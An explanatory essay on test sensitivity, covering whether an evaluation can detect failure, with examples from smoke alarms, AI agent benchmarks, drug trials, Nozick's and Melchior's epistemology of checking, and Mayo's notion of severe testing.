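# Test sensitivity: whether an evaluation can detect failure of the system it assesses

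## What does it mean for a test to be able to detect failure?

Test sensitivity is a test's ability to return a different result when the thing being tested is faulty. Medicine, statistics, software engineering and the philosophy of knowledge each have their own version of the idea. People who evaluate AI models have recently had to consider it too, since a model may pass a safety evaluation because it is safe or because the evaluation could not have detected that it was unsafe.

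A smoke alarm with a flat battery is about the simplest example of a test that cannot detect failure. It is silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence is no evidence about fire, however many quiet nights go by. This is true even though there was no fire on any of those nights and the silence was correct each time.

Such alarms are common. *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (Firehouse, 2024) describes a US government survey in which 16% of households believed that all their alarms worked when at least one had a fault, and a third said that they never test them. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (MHCLG, 2026), from the English housing ministry, reports that an alarm was present but did not operate in 19% of the dwelling fires that crews attended in the year to March 2026. A missing or defective battery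 explains only about 5% of those cases. In 49% of them the smoke never reached the detector, and in another 17% the fire was in a part of the home that the system did not cover, so even a working alarm would not have sounded.

### The parts of an evaluation

Any evaluation has five parts. With the smoke alarm, the *system* is the house, the *property* is being free of fire, the *procedure* is the detector on the ceiling, and the *verdict* is silence or noise. The *ground truth* is the correct answer about whether there is a fire, which someone has to establish by other means, such as going downstairs to look. A failure is the absence of the property, which here means a fire. A pass is any verdict that reports no failure, whether or not there is one, so silence is a pass. The flat battery is a defect in the procedure rather than a failure, because the house may still be free of fire.

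Much of the recent evidence about weak procedures comes from AI, where a few terms recur. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. With tools that let it look things up and change records, it becomes an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, describes red teaming as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A model used as a judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a human.

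*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which all five parts are easy to see. The system is an agent that handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The property is the ability to deal with requests within the company's rules. The procedure is a conversation with a customer, played by a second language model, followed by a comparison of the company's database with an annotated goal state, which serves as the ground truth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) states the rule for the verdict, which is that the agent succeeds if and only if the database ends up matching the expected outcome.

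Terminology varies between institutions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the system being assessed an "application" in one of its evaluation programmes. In its request for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### Two tests on a hundred systems

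Suppose we test 100 systems, 10 of which are faulty. Test A flags 8 of the faulty systems and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Test B passes all 100.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems flagged | 8 | 0 |
| Faulty systems passed (misses) | 2 | 10 |
| Sound systems flagged (false alarms) | 9 | 0 |
| Sound systems passed | 81 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts | 89 | 90 |
| Faulty systems among those passed | 2 of 83 | 10 of 100 |

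A miss occurs when the test passes a faulty system, and a false alarm occurs when it reports failure in a sound one. The detection rate is the probability that the test reports failure when the system is faulty, which is 8 in 10 (80%) for A and zero for B. The medical term for this is sensitivity. Specificity is the proportion of sound systems that the test passes, which is 81 in 90 (90%) for A and 100% for B. Medical texts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* define both in terms of "positive" results, which correspond to reports of failure, and "negative" results, which correspond to passes. These terms can confuse a newcomer because a positive result is bad news.

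B gives 90 correct verdicts and A gives 89, but B scores higher only because faults are rare. If a fraction *p* of the systems is faulty, B is right in 1 − *p* of cases, while A is right in 0.8*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.1*p*. B is therefore ahead whenever fewer than one system in nine is faulty. If 50 of the 100 systems were faulty, A would be right 85 times and B 50 times. Accuracy is a bad way to choose a test for rare faults, because a test that passes every system can score highest.

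Someone whose system has passed a test wants to know how likely the system is to have a fault anyway. After a pass on test B, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test, but after a pass on test A it is 2 in 83, or about 2.4%.

The same result is easier to calculate with odds. The odds of a fault are the number of faulty systems divided by the number of sound ones, here 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A verdict multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict if the system is faulty, divided by its probability if the system is sound. The ratio for a pass from A is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Multiplying 1/9 by 0.2/0.9 gives 2/81, or two faulty systems for every 81 sound ones, which matches the 2 in 83 in the table. The ratio for a pass from B is 1/1, so the odds don't change. The ratio for a flag from A is 0.8/0.1, or 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 9, so 8 of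 the 17 systems it flags are faulty. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) teach eye doctors the same step, from "pretest" to "posttest" odds, in *Likelihood ratios*. The commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a test "useless" if its positive result has a ratio of 1.

A test can have a high detection rate and still be uninformative. A Test C that flags every system would have a detection rate of 100% and a specificity of zero. A flag from it would have a ratio of 1/1, so nobody would learn anything from C either. Many real tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which the score counts as a failure. Lowering the cutoff moves the test towards C, with more faults caught and more false alarms, while raising it moves the test towards B.

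Test A's figures are plausible for a diagnostic test. The worked example in *TRIAGE*, a paper on how to report the performance of medical AI, has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.875, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.229 for a negative result. Yet about 5.4% of the patients with a negative result have the disease, against 2.4% for A, mainly because the disease is about twice as common in that example as faults are among the hundred systems. The chance of a fault after a pass therefore depends on the starting odds as well as on the test. The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* treats laboratory research as a "diagnostic machine" that takes in hypotheses and returns positive or negative results, with a sensitivity, a specificity and likelihood ratios.

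### Which failures a detection rate covers

A detection rate applies to a particular class of failures, and with smoke alarms the choice of class matters a good deal. The American fire-safety association NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* covers only fires large enough to trigger an alarm. Hardwired alarms operated in 94% of those and battery-powered ones in 81%. England's housing ministry, MHCLG, counts every dwelling fire that crews attended. Alarms operated in 58% of these and 23% of the homes had none, so alarms operated in about three-quarters of the fires in homes that had one. The two countries differ in other ways, but part of the gap presumably comes from fires whose smoke never reached the detector. The English figure is also biased, because it omits fires that an alarm caught early enough for the household to put out without calling the fire service.

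*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to Test B in τ-bench. Some of the benchmark's tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise that the rules forbid it and leave the booking alone. The benchmark scores an unchanged database as success on these tasks, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them. They make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that returned empty replies.

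The resemblance to Test B is only partial. On an impossible task, comparing the databases catches an agent that breaks the rule and changes the ticket, but not one that doesn't know the rule and does nothing. The procedure therefore has a high detection rate for the first kind of failure and a rate of zero for the second, and a single percentage for the whole benchmark would hide this difference.

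The choice of inputs can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues mention the function relu, which returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for negative ones. A programmer who tests an implementation of relu only on negative numbers will see zero every time, whether the code is correct or returns zero for everything. Using a model as a judge does not remove the problem. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

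Some of the faults Zhu and colleagues found produce false alarms instead, making an agent appear to fail when it hasn't. In the Chrome section of the OSWorld benchmark, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's makers wrote the scoring code. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. A low score on those tasks is weak evidence of incapacity because a capable agent could also fail them, just as a pass is weak evidence of skill on tasks that a do-nothing agent can pass.

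### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Test B lacks what drug regulators call "assay sensitivity". The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the American edition of an international guideline, ICH E10, which EMA, the European medicines regulator, still lists as the version in force.

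Suppose a company compares a new drug with an established one, and patients do equally well on both. Both drugs may work. It is also possible that the new drug does nothing, and that the trial could not have told a working drug from a useless one because patients skipped their tablets or would have recovered anyway. According to *Through the looking glass*, an article on such trials, this second possibility motivated much of the FDA's 2010 draft guidance: without an untreated group, a finding of no difference may mean that neither drug would have beaten a placebo.

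The harm from a lack of assay sensitivity depends on what the trial is meant to show. A superiority trial tests whether the new drug beats its comparator. If the trial lacks assay sensitivity, it will not show this, and a good drug may go unrecognised. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is no worse than the established one by more than a set margin. If this trial lacks assay sensitivity, the result can be a miss, in which a useless drug is judged non-inferior. The margin guards against part of this risk. If the established drug reliably lowered blood pressure by at least 5 points more than a placebo (an invented number), the margin could not exceed 5, because a new drug that is 5 points worse might have no effect at all.

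The two designs also give sponsors different incentives. The sponsor of a superiority trial has a strong reason to run it carefully, since careless work tends to hide the difference the sponsor needs to show. In a non-inferiority trial, according to the FDA text, the motive to prevent such errors may be much weaker. Poor compliance with the treatment shrinks the difference between a good drug and a bad one. So do assessors who know that every patient is on a potentially active drug and lean towards reading blood pressures as back to normal. But imprecise measurement works against the sponsor, because it widens the statistical uncertainty and makes non-inferiority harder to show.

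A trial that finds one treatment better than another has shown that it had assay sensitivity. This is the reasoning behind the three-arm trial, which gives some patients the new drug, some the established drug and some a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a drug that works, so a poor result for the new drug counts against that drug. Without a placebo arm, the evidence for assay sensitivity is indirect. Similar trials must have reliably separated the established drug from placebo, and the new trial must have followed their design and conduct. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis* describes a trial that relied on this kind of indirect evidence. Its planners considered adding a deliberately inferior arm, in which patients would not resume treatment after a flare, but decided against it, partly because earlier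 trials with the same outcome measures had distinguished drug from placebo.

For some conditions, no such record exists. The guideline's examples include depression, anxiety and angina. Nobody doubts that the standard drugs for these conditions work, yet well-run trials regularly fail to show them superior to placebo, because patients on placebo improve a lot and by varying amounts. Researchers therefore can't establish a minimum effect for the standard drug on which to base a margin. Without one, a finding that a new drug is "no worse than the standard drug" does not show whether the new drug works.

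Researchers have often claimed that two treatments are equivalent because a trial found no difference between them. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a failed attempt to show a difference, and a quarter of the reports had 20 patients or fewer in each group. A trial that small will miss most differences of moderate size, so its failure to find one is weak evidence of equivalence. These figures are thirty years old, and current practice may be better or worse.

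### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

Clinicians and statisticians use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate, which is a frequency across many faulty systems. Assay sensitivity is a closely related property of a whole trial, but the guideline attaches no percentage to it. AI researchers often use "sensitivity" in an unrelated sense, to mean a model's tendency to answer differently when someone rewords the question. That sense describes the model being tested, not the test.

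Epistemologists use "sensitivity" in a third sense, for a counterfactual condition on a particular verdict. A pass is sensitive if the test would not have given it had the system been faulty. A test can have a high detection rate and still fail this condition for a particular system. Test A catches 80% of faults. Suppose that the two faulty systems it missed share a kind of fault that A never registers, and that this is the only kind at all likely to occur in a new system. A's detection rate over the original hundred is still 80%, but it would have passed the new system whether or not that system was faulty.

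## When does a procedure count as a check at all?

The counterfactual condition comes from Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who made it part of a definition of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Guido Melchior, a philosopher at the University of Graz, later argued that it belongs to checking instead. Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, gives Nozick's definition in full. A person knows a claim *p* by a method *M* when four conditions hold:

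1. Truth: *p* is true.
2. Belief: the person believes *p* by way of *M*.
3. Sensitivity: if *p* were false and the person used *M* to find out whether *p*, the person would not believe *p* by way of *M*.
4. Adherence: if *p* were true and the person used *M* to find out whether *p*, the person would believe *p* by way of *M*.

If *p* is the claim that a system is sound, a test without sensitivity would miss a fault, and one without adherence would raise a false alarm.

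In *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, Kelly Becker (2025) recounts the case that led Nozick to mention methods in his account of knowledge. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have told her that he was at home and doing fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Yet she surely knows he is well, because she is looking at him. The problem goes away if we hold her method fixed, because if he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have seen it. The same restriction applies to tests. A test gets no credit for a fault it would have missed, even if customers would have reported that fault a week later.

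Philosophers usually explain "if *p* were false" using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. To work out what would have happened if *p* were false, we look at the nearest worlds where *p* is false, meaning those that are otherwise as close as possible to the actual world. For a smoke alarm, these worlds have the same house and the same detector, plus a fire of the kind that could start there. We ignore worlds where smoke behaves differently. In *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022) write that a world where a few more hemp seeds fell into a bowl of porridge this morning is very near ours, while a world with different physical laws is far away. They add that philosophers disagree about whether worlds have a single objective ordering by nearness or whether the ordering varies with our interests.

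### Melchior's account of checking

In *Knowing and Checking*, Melchior (2019) argues that sensitivity is necessary for checking but plausibly not for knowing. On his account, a person has checked that *p* is true if they used a method in order to find out whether *p*, the method has the right counterfactual profile (above all, sensitivity), and it accurately indicated that *p*.

The requirement of intent excludes a user who finds a bug by accident. The requirement of a suitable method excludes a driver who tosses a coin to find out whether her brakes work, even if the result happens to be correct. Because the verdict must also be accurate, nobody has checked that a system is sound if it isn't, however good the test. Melchior does not require the person checking to know that the method is sensitive.

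Melchior also uses intent to identify the method, which he takes to be the one the checker intended to use. This matters because any run of a test fits many descriptions, such as "running the tests" and "running the tests on this laptop with yesterday's data", and what the test would have returned in other circumstances can depend on the description. Peter Baumann, one of his critics, objects that people often cannot describe their own method fully enough to settle which one they used. Melchior (2023), in *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking*, accepts this as a practical difficulty. It is probably a smaller one in software testing, where much of the method is written down.

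Baumann also doubts that the account fits the ordinary use of "check". In his example, a substance catches fire under certain conditions, and a chemist looks up a chart which says that only phosphorus does so. The chemist says "I just checked", which sounds right even if the method was insensitive. Melchior thinks that a reliable chart would be a sensitive method here. He adds that we use "checked" generously after a method has given the right answer, but that before anyone has used the method, it would be odd to say we can check something with it if it returns the same answer whatever the facts. Baumann may well be right about ordinary usage, but someone choosing a test has to judge it before the result is in, so Melchior's stricter sense is the useful one for that purpose.

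### Random, opposing and monotonous methods

Melchior names three kinds of method that cannot be used to check anything.

A random method gives verdicts that do not depend on the facts. Suppose a language model grades answers, and the scoring script records a pass or fail at random whenever it cannot parse the grade. For those answers, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the script records passes 90% of the time.

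An opposing method always gives the wrong verdict. Command-line programs conventionally return zero when they succeed, so a script that treats zero as a failure will reject every sound build and pass every faulty one. Melchior assumes that the user doesn't realise the verdicts are always wrong. The assumption matters because a user who did could reverse each verdict and have a perfect test.

A monotonous method gives the same verdict whether the claim is true or false. Test B, which passed all hundred systems, was monotonous. A software test that runs a calculation but never compares the result with anything is also monotonous, since it passes whatever the result. Melchior's main example is bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs to argue that the source is reliable. Monotonous methods are probably the hardest of the three to notice. Users notice a problem with an opposing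 script as soon as it rejects a sound build, whereas a monotonous test gives a sound build the same verdict as a good test would.

Melchior classes all three as "strongly insensitive", meaning that if *p* were false, the method would still indicate that *p* is true. This is slightly too strong for random methods, which only might indicate *p*. They still fail the sensitivity condition, which requires that the method would *not* indicate *p* if *p* were false.

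Test C flagged every system. It meets the sensitivity condition trivially, because a test that never passes anything never passes a faulty system. But it lacks adherence, since it never passes a sound system either. Nobody could use it to check that a system is sound.

### Being right without checking

Many epistemologists now prefer a different condition on knowledge, called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Gardiner and Zaharatos introduce safety with Bertrand Russell's example of the stopped clock. A man looks at a clock at 3 pm and correctly concludes that it is 3 pm, but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. His belief is unsafe because he would have been wrong if he had looked at any other time that day.

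We assess a belief's sensitivity by supposing that the claim is false and asking whether the person would still believe it. For safety, we instead suppose that the person believes the claim on the same basis and ask whether it could easily be false.

The difference shows up when faults are rare. If an office stamps "approved" on every build of a mature program, and one build in a thousand is faulty, the stamp is nearly always right, like Test B. Its approvals are safe only if the world would have to be very different for them to be wrong, and a low probability of error does not guarantee that. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but the world need not be very different for it to win, so the belief that it has lost is unsafe. The approvals are also unsafe if the program's faults arise by chance in a similar way, but safe if a fault could only get in through a long series of improbable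 mistakes. In either case the stamp checks nothing, because a faulty build would have got the same approval.

Melchior makes the point with an invented disease, exotitis, which is so rare that this patient would have it only in remote possible worlds. A doctor who consults only the statistics will conclude, safely and correctly, that the patient doesn't have it. But the statistics would have led the doctor to the same conclusion if the patient had been ill. Gardiner and Zaharatos give a legal version. Only Jake and Barbara had access to a building where a violent crime took place, and an investigator charges Jake because men commit nearly all crimes of that type. Jake did commit the crime, and given that he did, he is guilty in all the nearby worlds, so the belief that he is guilty is safe. But the crime statistics would have been the same if he had been innocent.

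In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) draws the more radical conclusion that having safely true beliefs serves no recognisable epistemic interest. According to Piller, we want to be safe from error ourselves, and we achieve that by being sensitive to the relevant distinctions.

Sensitivity does not catch every mistake either. In another of Gardiner and Zaharatos's cases, Basil tests positive for a genetic disease that affects one person in a thousand. The test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, so the probability that he has the disease is about 2%. Basil makes the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is and becomes convinced that he has it, which happens to be true. His belief is safe because his parents' genes guarantee that he has the disease. The test is also reasonable, since it would probably have come back negative if he had been healthy.

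### Which failure is the nearest one?

A program can be faulty in many ways, but the sensitivity condition concerns only the nearest fault. For a finished program, this is plausibly something small, such as a rounding error in one function. A test that detects only crashes then fails the condition, as Test A did when the only likely fault was one it never detects. More worryingly, a test can satisfy the condition by detecting the small, nearby fault even if it would miss a remote but disastrous one.

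One problem is that "the program is sound" is too broad a claim. Melchior allows for narrower checks of whether *p* or a particular alternative *q* is true. Checking that Peter rather than somebody else cleaned the kitchen takes a different method from checking that he cleaned the kitchen rather than the bathroom. Similarly, a crash test can check that a program runs rather than crashes without checking that it rounds correctly. Baumann thinks that all checking is contrastive in this way. Melchior disagrees, because someone who looks for milk in the fridge usually wants to know only whether there is any, with no particular alternative in mind. Even if Melchior is right, Baumann's view is more useful for testing, because testers who adopt it have to name the faults that a test is supposed to exclude.

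Gardiner and Zaharatos offer a way to decide which faults to name. They use the relevant alternatives theory, which holds that evidence must rule out the relevant ways of being wrong and may ignore the rest. Safety helps to identify the relevant errors, which are those that could easily have happened. Sensitivity explains what it means to rule one out: the evidence would have been different if that error had occurred.

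Gardiner and Zaharatos apply this framework to a wrestler, Ronda, who comes back from a month abroad and wants to know whether she has gained less than five pounds. Her jeans still fit, but that rules out very little, since they could still fit if she had gained more than five pounds of muscle. Her scales show a gain of one pound, which is much better evidence. If she is worried that the scales are broken, she can try a second set or weigh a dumbbell whose weight she knows. No weighing can rule out every version of the possibility that the scales weigh everything else correctly but have recently begun to under-report her weight. That could not easily happen, though, so she may ignore it. Gardiner and Zaharatos also use the framework to interpret philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo's notion of severity, a measure of how hard a test has probed a claim. Mayo (2023), in *Sensitivity and Severity*,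 calls their paper "illuminating".

One problem with using safety alone to choose the relevant errors is that the rubber stamp can qualify as a check. If faults are remote enough, none of them is relevant, so the stamp has nothing to rule out. Danilo Šuster, another critic of Melchior, defends something close to this result. He would restrict sensitivity to "seriously possible" worlds and argues that the restricted condition is equivalent to safety. On this view, the doctor who consults only the statistics on exotitis meets the condition.

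Melchior replies that a possibility becomes serious once we are checking for it. Exotitis may be irrelevant when a patient comes in with a sprained ankle, but not when we are checking whether she has it. This seems right, and Gardiner and Zaharatos can accept it, since they note that some versions of the theory also count an error as relevant when someone raises it or takes it seriously. So a test of a system must be able to detect the faults that could easily occur and any fault it is specifically meant to find, however improbable.

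Šuster also objects that methods can be more or less appropriate for checking. A doctor who combines the statistics with observations of the patient, for example, is more responsive to the facts than one who only reads a table. Melchior agrees that there are degrees, so long as the method is not strongly insensitive, but he says that this doctor has checked how likely the disease is, not whether the patient has it. That distinction is hard to maintain for real tests. Test A misses two faults in ten, so a pass also gives the user only a probability that the system has no fault. An all-or-nothing condition can identify procedures that check nothing, but it is less helpful for comparing imperfect ones.

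### Knowing without checking

The standard objections to Nozick's condition arose in debates about knowledge, and several of them are much weaker when the condition is applied to checking.

The objection from induction is that we know many things we have not looked at. In an example from Ernest Sosa, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed the same thing if it had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive. Yet he seems to know where the bag is going. Robert Weston Siscoe's *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* points out that the man has not *checked* that the bag reached the bottom. To do that, he would have to go down and look. The example therefore suggests that sensitivity is a condition on checking but not on knowledge. In the same way, a team may know from long experience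 that its next release will work, without having checked it.

Siscoe finds a gap in Melchior's theory. Melchior claims that once we start checking something, we tend to think that we don't know it, but it is unclear why we would think so if knowledge doesn't require sensitivity. Siscoe suggests that we think so because we accept a norm against inquiring into what we already know. Such a norm would explain why "I know that it is raining, but I'm going to check whether it is raining" sounds odd, though he acknowledges that double-checking "just to be certain" sounds fine. Melchior thinks that appealing to the norm reverses the order of explanation, because inquiry is pointless when we already know. His own guess is that we apply the standard for checking to knowing as well, and he concedes that this is a psychological hypothesis that someone ought to test.

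Becker still defends a revised form of sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. He addresses a puzzle about knowing that one's own belief is not false. Omar, who is trustworthy, tells a friend that his shoes are new. The friend believes him, and also believes that she is not mistaken about this. But if she were mistaken, she would still think that she wasn't. Building on work by Fred Dretske, Becker proposes testing her reasons instead of her belief. She thinks she is not mistaken because Omar isn't lying or confused, she thinks that because he is trustworthy, and she thinks he is trustworthy because of her past experience of him. Becker requires that each reason would not hold if the claim it directly supports were false. He does not require her past experience to vary with the final conclusion, because counterfactuals do not always chain together. For example, it can be true that a man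 would wear red suspenders if he were a fireman, and that his outfit would look funny if he wore red suspenders, but it doesn't follow that he would look funny as a fireman.

Becker claims only that his reading of the counterfactuals in Omar's case is defensible. Even if it is correct, his condition would be too weak a requirement for checking. A manager might trust the latest test report because earlier reports were accurate. Becker's condition could allow the manager to know that the latest report is not mistaken. But the earlier reports would be the same if the latest one were mistaken, so rereading them does not check it.

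### Closure

Sensitivity violates closure, the principle that someone who knows *p*, and knows that *p* entails *q*, also knows *q*. Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra in a pen. Had there been no zebra, the pen would have been empty or held some other animal, and the visitor would have noticed, so looking is a sensitive way to find out whether there is a zebra. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But had it been a cleverly painted mule, it would still have looked like a zebra to the visitor. On Nozick's account, the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but does not know that it isn't a painted mule, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

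This is the result we should want for checking. Suppose a set of tests would catch any ordinary bug in a program. If the program is correct, then it is not a faulty program whose faults a tampered test script is hiding. The tests are sensitive to whether the program is correct, because the nearest faulty version has an ordinary bug, but they are not sensitive to tampering, because a tampered script would also have reported a pass. Someone who wants to rule out tampering has to inspect the script, because they cannot deduce the answer from the pass. Baumann proposes a restricted closure principle for checking that makes an exception for anything the checker had to take for granted, and it leads to the same conclusion about the zebra.

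A case from Saul Kripke is harder to accept. A man is looking at a real red barn in a district full of fake barn fronts, none of which can be red. If there had been no red barn, he would not have thought he saw one. If there had been no barn at all, he might have been looking at a fake in another colour and taken it for a barn. He can therefore check that there is a red barn, but not that there is a barn. Melchior accepts this conclusion to keep his account unified and calls it a very special case. He adds that safety, which philosophers often prefer because it is supposed to preserve closure, violates closure in the same kind of case.

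### One-sided methods and necessary truths

Steven Luper-Foy objected in 1984 that methods that can deliver only one answer cannot be sensitive on Nozick's account, although they can plausibly give us knowledge. One example is a program that searches for a proof that some code is correct, reports "proved" if it finds one, and otherwise runs on without an answer. Nozick's condition concerns cases where the person uses the method to arrive at a belief, and the only belief this method can produce is that the code is correct.

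Melchior holds that checking does not have this problem, apparently because his condition requires only that the method would not indicate *p* if *p* were false, and a method that gives no result indicates nothing. The proof search therefore qualifies, provided that nobody counts running out of time as a pass. A smoke alarm is one-sided in the other direction, but its users do count silence as a pass.

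Necessary truths are a problem for sensitivity accounts of checking, as they are for sensitivity accounts of knowledge. Whether a fully specified sorting algorithm sorts every possible list correctly is a matter of mathematics, so if it does, there is no possible world in which it doesn't. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement about what would happen if it didn't is automatically true. This includes the statement that a given check would have detected the failure, so every check, even a coin toss, counts as sensitive to the claim that the algorithm is correct.

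Nozick dropped the sensitivity condition for necessary truths and relied on adherence. Duncan Pritchard, who defends safety, also asks whether the same method could easily lead to a false belief about a neighbouring claim. Coin tossing fails this test. Melchior's counterexample is René, who belongs to a cult in 1950. Its members believe everything on a list, given without proofs, of the theorems that Fermat proved plus Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved. Everything on the list is necessarily true, so René could not easily go wrong by trusting it, but he hardly knows that the last theorem is true.

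Melchior proposes including impossible worlds, in which a necessary truth is false. In the nearest world where Fermat's last theorem is false, the list presumably still includes it, so reading the list is not a check. Šuster objects that Fermat was too good a mathematician to have written the theorem down had it been false. Melchior thinks that Fermat probably lacked the tools to prove it and could easily have believed it anyway. Impossible worlds remain controversial, and Melchior concedes that the standard theory would be preferable, all else being equal. A tester can often avoid the dispute by running the same procedure on a similar sorting method known to be wrong and seeing whether that method passes.

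## How much does a pass tell you?

Mayo's notion of severity turns the yes-or-no sensitivity condition into a probability, which makes it possible to compare imperfect tests. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two requirements that data must meet to support a hypothesis *H*:

1. S1: *H* agrees with the data, so it passes the test.
2. S2: with high probability, *H* would not have passed so well if it were false.

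The probability in S2 is the severity with which *H* has passed. S1 is easy to meet, and Test B always meets it because it passed all hundred systems. If a test returns only "pass" or "fail", the severity of a pass is the test's detection rate for the faults in question, which is 80% for Test A and zero for Test B. If results come in degrees, severity differs from the detection rate because it also depends on how well the system passed.

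Mayo's condition is also counterfactual, but she explains in *Sensitivity and Severity* that she doesn't use possible worlds. Her probabilities describe how often a method would give each result if we used it repeatedly on a system with a given fault.

### Severity and power

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it reports an effect of a given size if there is one, or its detection rate for a fault of that size. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) uses an example that we can read as a test for lead in a population's blood. The acceptable mean is 12 units, and individual levels have a standard deviation of 2. Researchers sample 100 people, so the sample mean has a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.2. The test reports an excess if the sample mean is above about 12.4, which happens 2.5% of the time when the true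 mean is 12.

Suppose the test reports no excess, and we want to know whether the true mean is at most 12.2. If it were 12.2, the sample mean would exceed the cutoff only 17% of the time, so a pass alone is weak evidence for the claim. The observed sample mean can provide stronger evidence. Suppose it was 11.8, which is two standard errors below 12.2. If the true mean were 12.2, 97.7% of samples would have given a higher figure, so the claim has passed with a severity of 0.977.

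| Sample mean (all passes) | Power against a mean of 12.2 | Severity of "at most 12.2" |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8 | 0.169 | 0.977 |
| 12.1 | 0.169 | 0.691 |
| 12.3 | 0.169 | 0.309 |
| 12.39 | 0.169 | 0.171 |

We calculate power from the cutoff before seeing the data, so it is the same for every pass, whereas severity depends on the actual result. The two are nearly equal for a sample mean of 12.39, which only just passes, so power is the severity of the narrowest possible pass.

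The same result can also support one claim but not another. Mayo and Spanos imagine someone who gets a sample mean of 12.3 and claims that the true mean is at most 12.1. That claim has a severity of only 0.16, because a true mean of 12.1 would give a sample mean above 12.3 just 16% of the time. The weaker claim that the true mean is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997. A report of no excess is therefore incomplete unless it states how large an excess the result rules out.

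Severity and power are easy to confuse, as The Bactra Review's reviewer of Mayo's 1996 book, *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, admits to having done. Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, points out a difference that matters for large samples. The power to detect a fixed excess approaches 1 as the sample grows. But if the true mean lies exactly at the edge of the claim, severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. Someone who accepts every claim with a severity above 0.95 will therefore be wrong in 5% of these borderline cases however much data they collect, unless they raise the threshold as the sample grows. This seems a minor problem, because it arises only at the edge. If the true mean were 12.5, a large enough sample would give the claim that it is at most 12.2 a severity near zero.

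### The objection from prior probability

Severity does not account for how common faults are. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief to update on evidence, consider this a serious defect. According to Spanos (2010), Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein hold that neglecting base rates undermines severity completely.

Mayo discusses one of their examples in a blog post, *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014). Isaac comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready for college, and he scores very well on a readiness test. If 5% of unready students would score as well (an invented figure), the claim that Isaac is ready has passed with a severity of 0.95. But, as with Basil's positive test for a rare disease, the claim is unlikely to be true. It has only about a 2% chance, even if every ready student would score that well.

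Mayo replies that the critics commit a fallacy. A student drawn at random from the town has a probability of 0.001 of being ready, but it doesn't follow that Isaac, the student drawn, has that probability. She would also prefer to infer how ready he is, which the example doesn't allow. Her first point has some force when we know more about Isaac than where he lives, or when he belongs to several groups with different rates. It has much less when a manufacturer knows the fault rate of a production line and must decide whether to ship the next item, since ignoring the rate would then be a costly mistake.

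In her 2025 article, Mayo answers a related criticism from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), who argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that severity neglects the context of research. They criticize an example in which researchers test whether the true mean water temperature exceeds 150°F. The sample averages 152°F, with a standard error of 1, and the claim that the true mean exceeds 153°F has a severity of 0.16. They object that this figure would be the same if the normal temperature were 100°F instead of 150°F. Mayo replies that the normal temperature is still part of the test. If it were 100°F, the sample average would be about 50 standard errors too high, and the researchers would suspect the thermometer. She adds that a result can fit 153°F far better than it fits 100°F without being good evidence for 153°F, because many temperatures lie in between.

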